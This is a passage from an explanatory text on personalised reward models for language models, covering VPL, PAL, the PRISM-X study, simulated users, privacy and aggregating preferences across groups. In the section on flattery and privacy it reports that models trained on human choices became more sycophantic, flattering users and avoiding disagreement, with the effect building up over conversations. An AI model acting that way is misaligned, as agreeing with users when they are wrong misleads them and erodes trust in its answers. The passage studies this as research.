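Suppose we want to learn only the weight a person gives to one feature, the two responses always differ by one unit of that feature, and the person's choices are fairly evenly split. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 2/√n.

| Comparisons | Standard error of the weight |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 19 (median PRISM participant) | 0.46 |
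| 67 (median Community Alignment annotator) | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.10 |

A weight of 0.5 means the person chooses the response with more of the feature 62% of the time. With 19 comparisons, we could hardly distinguish this person from someone who doesn't care about the feature. Developers can reduce the error by assuming people resemble the average user until their choices show otherwise, but users with unusual tastes then wait longest for a model that suits them. Developers can also choose more informative pairs, since a comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer reveals almost nothing about personal taste.

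Variational preference learning (VPL) tries to infer a person's tastes from a few choices without storing a profile under their name. One network, the encoder, reads some of the person's earlier choices and produces a bell curve over a hidden variable z, which is a list of numbers that stands for their preferences. The reward model then scores responses given z. Training aims to

maximise [ average log probability of the person's choices given z − KL(curve for this person, curve for people in general) ]

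The penalty keeps the person's curve close to the general one unless their choices justify a difference. After two or three choices, the curve should still be wide, reflecting the model's uncertainty about the person. However, the reward model may learn to ignore z and predict everyone's choices from the text alone, particularly if most people in the data have similar preferences.

According to Oh and colleagues, researchers have tested PAL and VPL mainly on synthetic data or preferences between images. PAL's tests included choices between generated pictures. Success on such data shows that the methods can recover differences when the data contains them, but real users may differ less clearly and answer less consistently.

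### Personalised models and the people they learned from

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back to judge models trained on their own earlier choices. In September 2025, almost two years after the original survey, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four anonymous models side by side:

- the standard Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM choices;
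- a version trained on the same choices with a personal setting for each participant;
- a standard Llama model whose instructions included the participant's demographics, in some cases with a summary of their earlier preferences.

The personal setting works much like the weights in a personal reward model. Training produces a set of shared components, and each user's weights combine them into ten artificial tokens that the model reads before the prompt. The study tested policies rather than reward models, so it provides evidence about the idea of shared features with personal weights but not direct evidence about PAL or VPL.

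Each person completed four rounds on different subjects, and in each round they had a separate conversation with each of the four models. One round was about emotional wellbeing, a subject that the original survey hadn't assigned. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first response (chance is 25%) and how they rated the whole conversation out of 100.

| Model | First response chosen | Rating compared with standard Llama |
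|---|---|---|
| Personal setting | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Personal instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled choices produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal setting added 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain. For the first response, the personal model's advantage over the pooled model was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). When one of these two models won, it was the personal one 53% of the time.

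Much of the difference between the four models may come from length. First responses averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for standard Llama and 262 for the model with personal instructions. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the pooled model's extra 49 characters would multiply its odds by 1.25 relative to standard Llama, and the observed figure was 1.31. The shorter responses of the model with personal instructions would multiply its odds by 0.82, close to the observed 0.80. But the personal setting still had a significant advantage after the researchers adjusted for length.

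Kirk and colleagues suggest that personalisation helped only a little because people with similar preferences may ask similar questions, so a model trained on pooled choices can partly adapt to them through the prompt. Another likely reason is that most participants had contributed only about six conversations. Changing tastes are a less convincing explanation, since 92% of participants agreed, when shown the instructions they had written in 2023, that these still described what they wanted.

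The experiment could have isolated the effect of personal data more directly by giving some participants a stranger's setting. If people liked a stranger's setting as much as their own, the extra 1.5 points would have to come from something else in the training method.

### Simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their demographics, values and written instructions. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the transcripts of the real person's conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

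| Who ranked the models | Same favourite as the participant | Agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, ranking compared with own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, and a random guess would match the favourite 25% of the time. Across all participants, the simulated users' preferences correlated at 0.98 or higher with those of the real users. But that correlation covers only four models. The most important comparison for a study of personalisation is between the pooled model and the personal one, and GPT-4o put the pooled model ahead when it judged the real conversations.

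The simulated users also strongly favoured whichever model came first. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. GPT-4o talked more about general policy debates and avoided some subjects that real people raised, such as abortion and immigration to the UK. A personalised reward model that works well for simulated users may therefore have learned differences between prompts written by researchers, and it still needs to be tested with real people.

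### Flattery and privacy

A personal reward model learns what a user chooses, which isn't always what's good for them. If a user tends to pick responses that agree with them, the model will give agreement a high weight. A policy trained on that reward will then agree with the user more often, even when the user is wrong.

*PRISM-X* found signs of this in both models trained on human choices. On a ten-point scale scored by GPT-5.4, these two models were 0.50 points more sycophantic than the others, meaning they flattered users and avoided disagreement more. They also acted more like a friend (0.63 points) and gave more specific answers (0.46 points). All three traits predicted higher ratings after adjustment for length, though specificity had by far the largest effect. Pooled training produced the same problem, so personalisation didn't cause it. But a personal reward can adapt to each user's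 weakness for flattery, while a shared one at least balances people who like flattery against those who don't.

Sycophancy also built up during conversations with real people. When a model was more sycophantic in one turn, the user tended to be more sycophantic in the next, and vice versa. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more sycophantic, so a test with simulated users would have missed this pattern.

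Personal rewards also require information that many people may not want to share. The developer has to keep a record of each person's choices, and choices between responses about religion, politics or health can reveal views that the person never stated. A list of weights is less detailed than the full record but can still serve as a profile. A hidden variable like VPL's can describe someone just as closely, even without a name attached.

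Participants in *PRISM-X* were more comfortable with personalisation methods that they controlled. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average acceptability rating was 74 for personalisation based on preferences they had stated or responses they had rated, and 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history or psychological traits. They considered chat history useful but felt that it gave them less control. These results suggest that users would more readily accept a reward model that learns from deliberate comparisons than one that learns from everything they write.

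### One answer for several people

Personal rewards don't settle what to do when people have to share an answer, such as a reply in a group chat or a page of advice on a public website. Suppose that a model knows how three users value three responses:

| Response | Users 1 and 2 | User 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

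A majority of people may prefer response A, while response B has the highest average reward and response C is best for whoever is worst off. These three rules for choosing a response use the same rewards, so predicting what each person wants more accurately wouldn't resolve the conflict.

Averaging rewards also requires a unit of reward to mean the same thing for everyone. Rewards learned from choices measure how consistently a person chooses. Someone who picks the more detailed response 95% of the time gets a reward gap of 2.9 between the two responses, and someone who picks it 75% of the time gets 1.1, even if detail matters equally to both and the second person is less careful. Averaging their rewards would give the more consistent person over twice as much influence. Rescaling would remove this advantage but, as with PRISM's ratings, it would also remove real differences.

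The developer also has to choose how much weight each group gets. Wu and Bodhwani point out that equal weights make the result depend on how the developer draws the boundaries between groups. If the developer splits one of two groups into two groups with the same opinion, their combined share of the weight rises from a half to two thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting by population avoids this if every person belongs to exactly one group, but then a small group can again lose every time.
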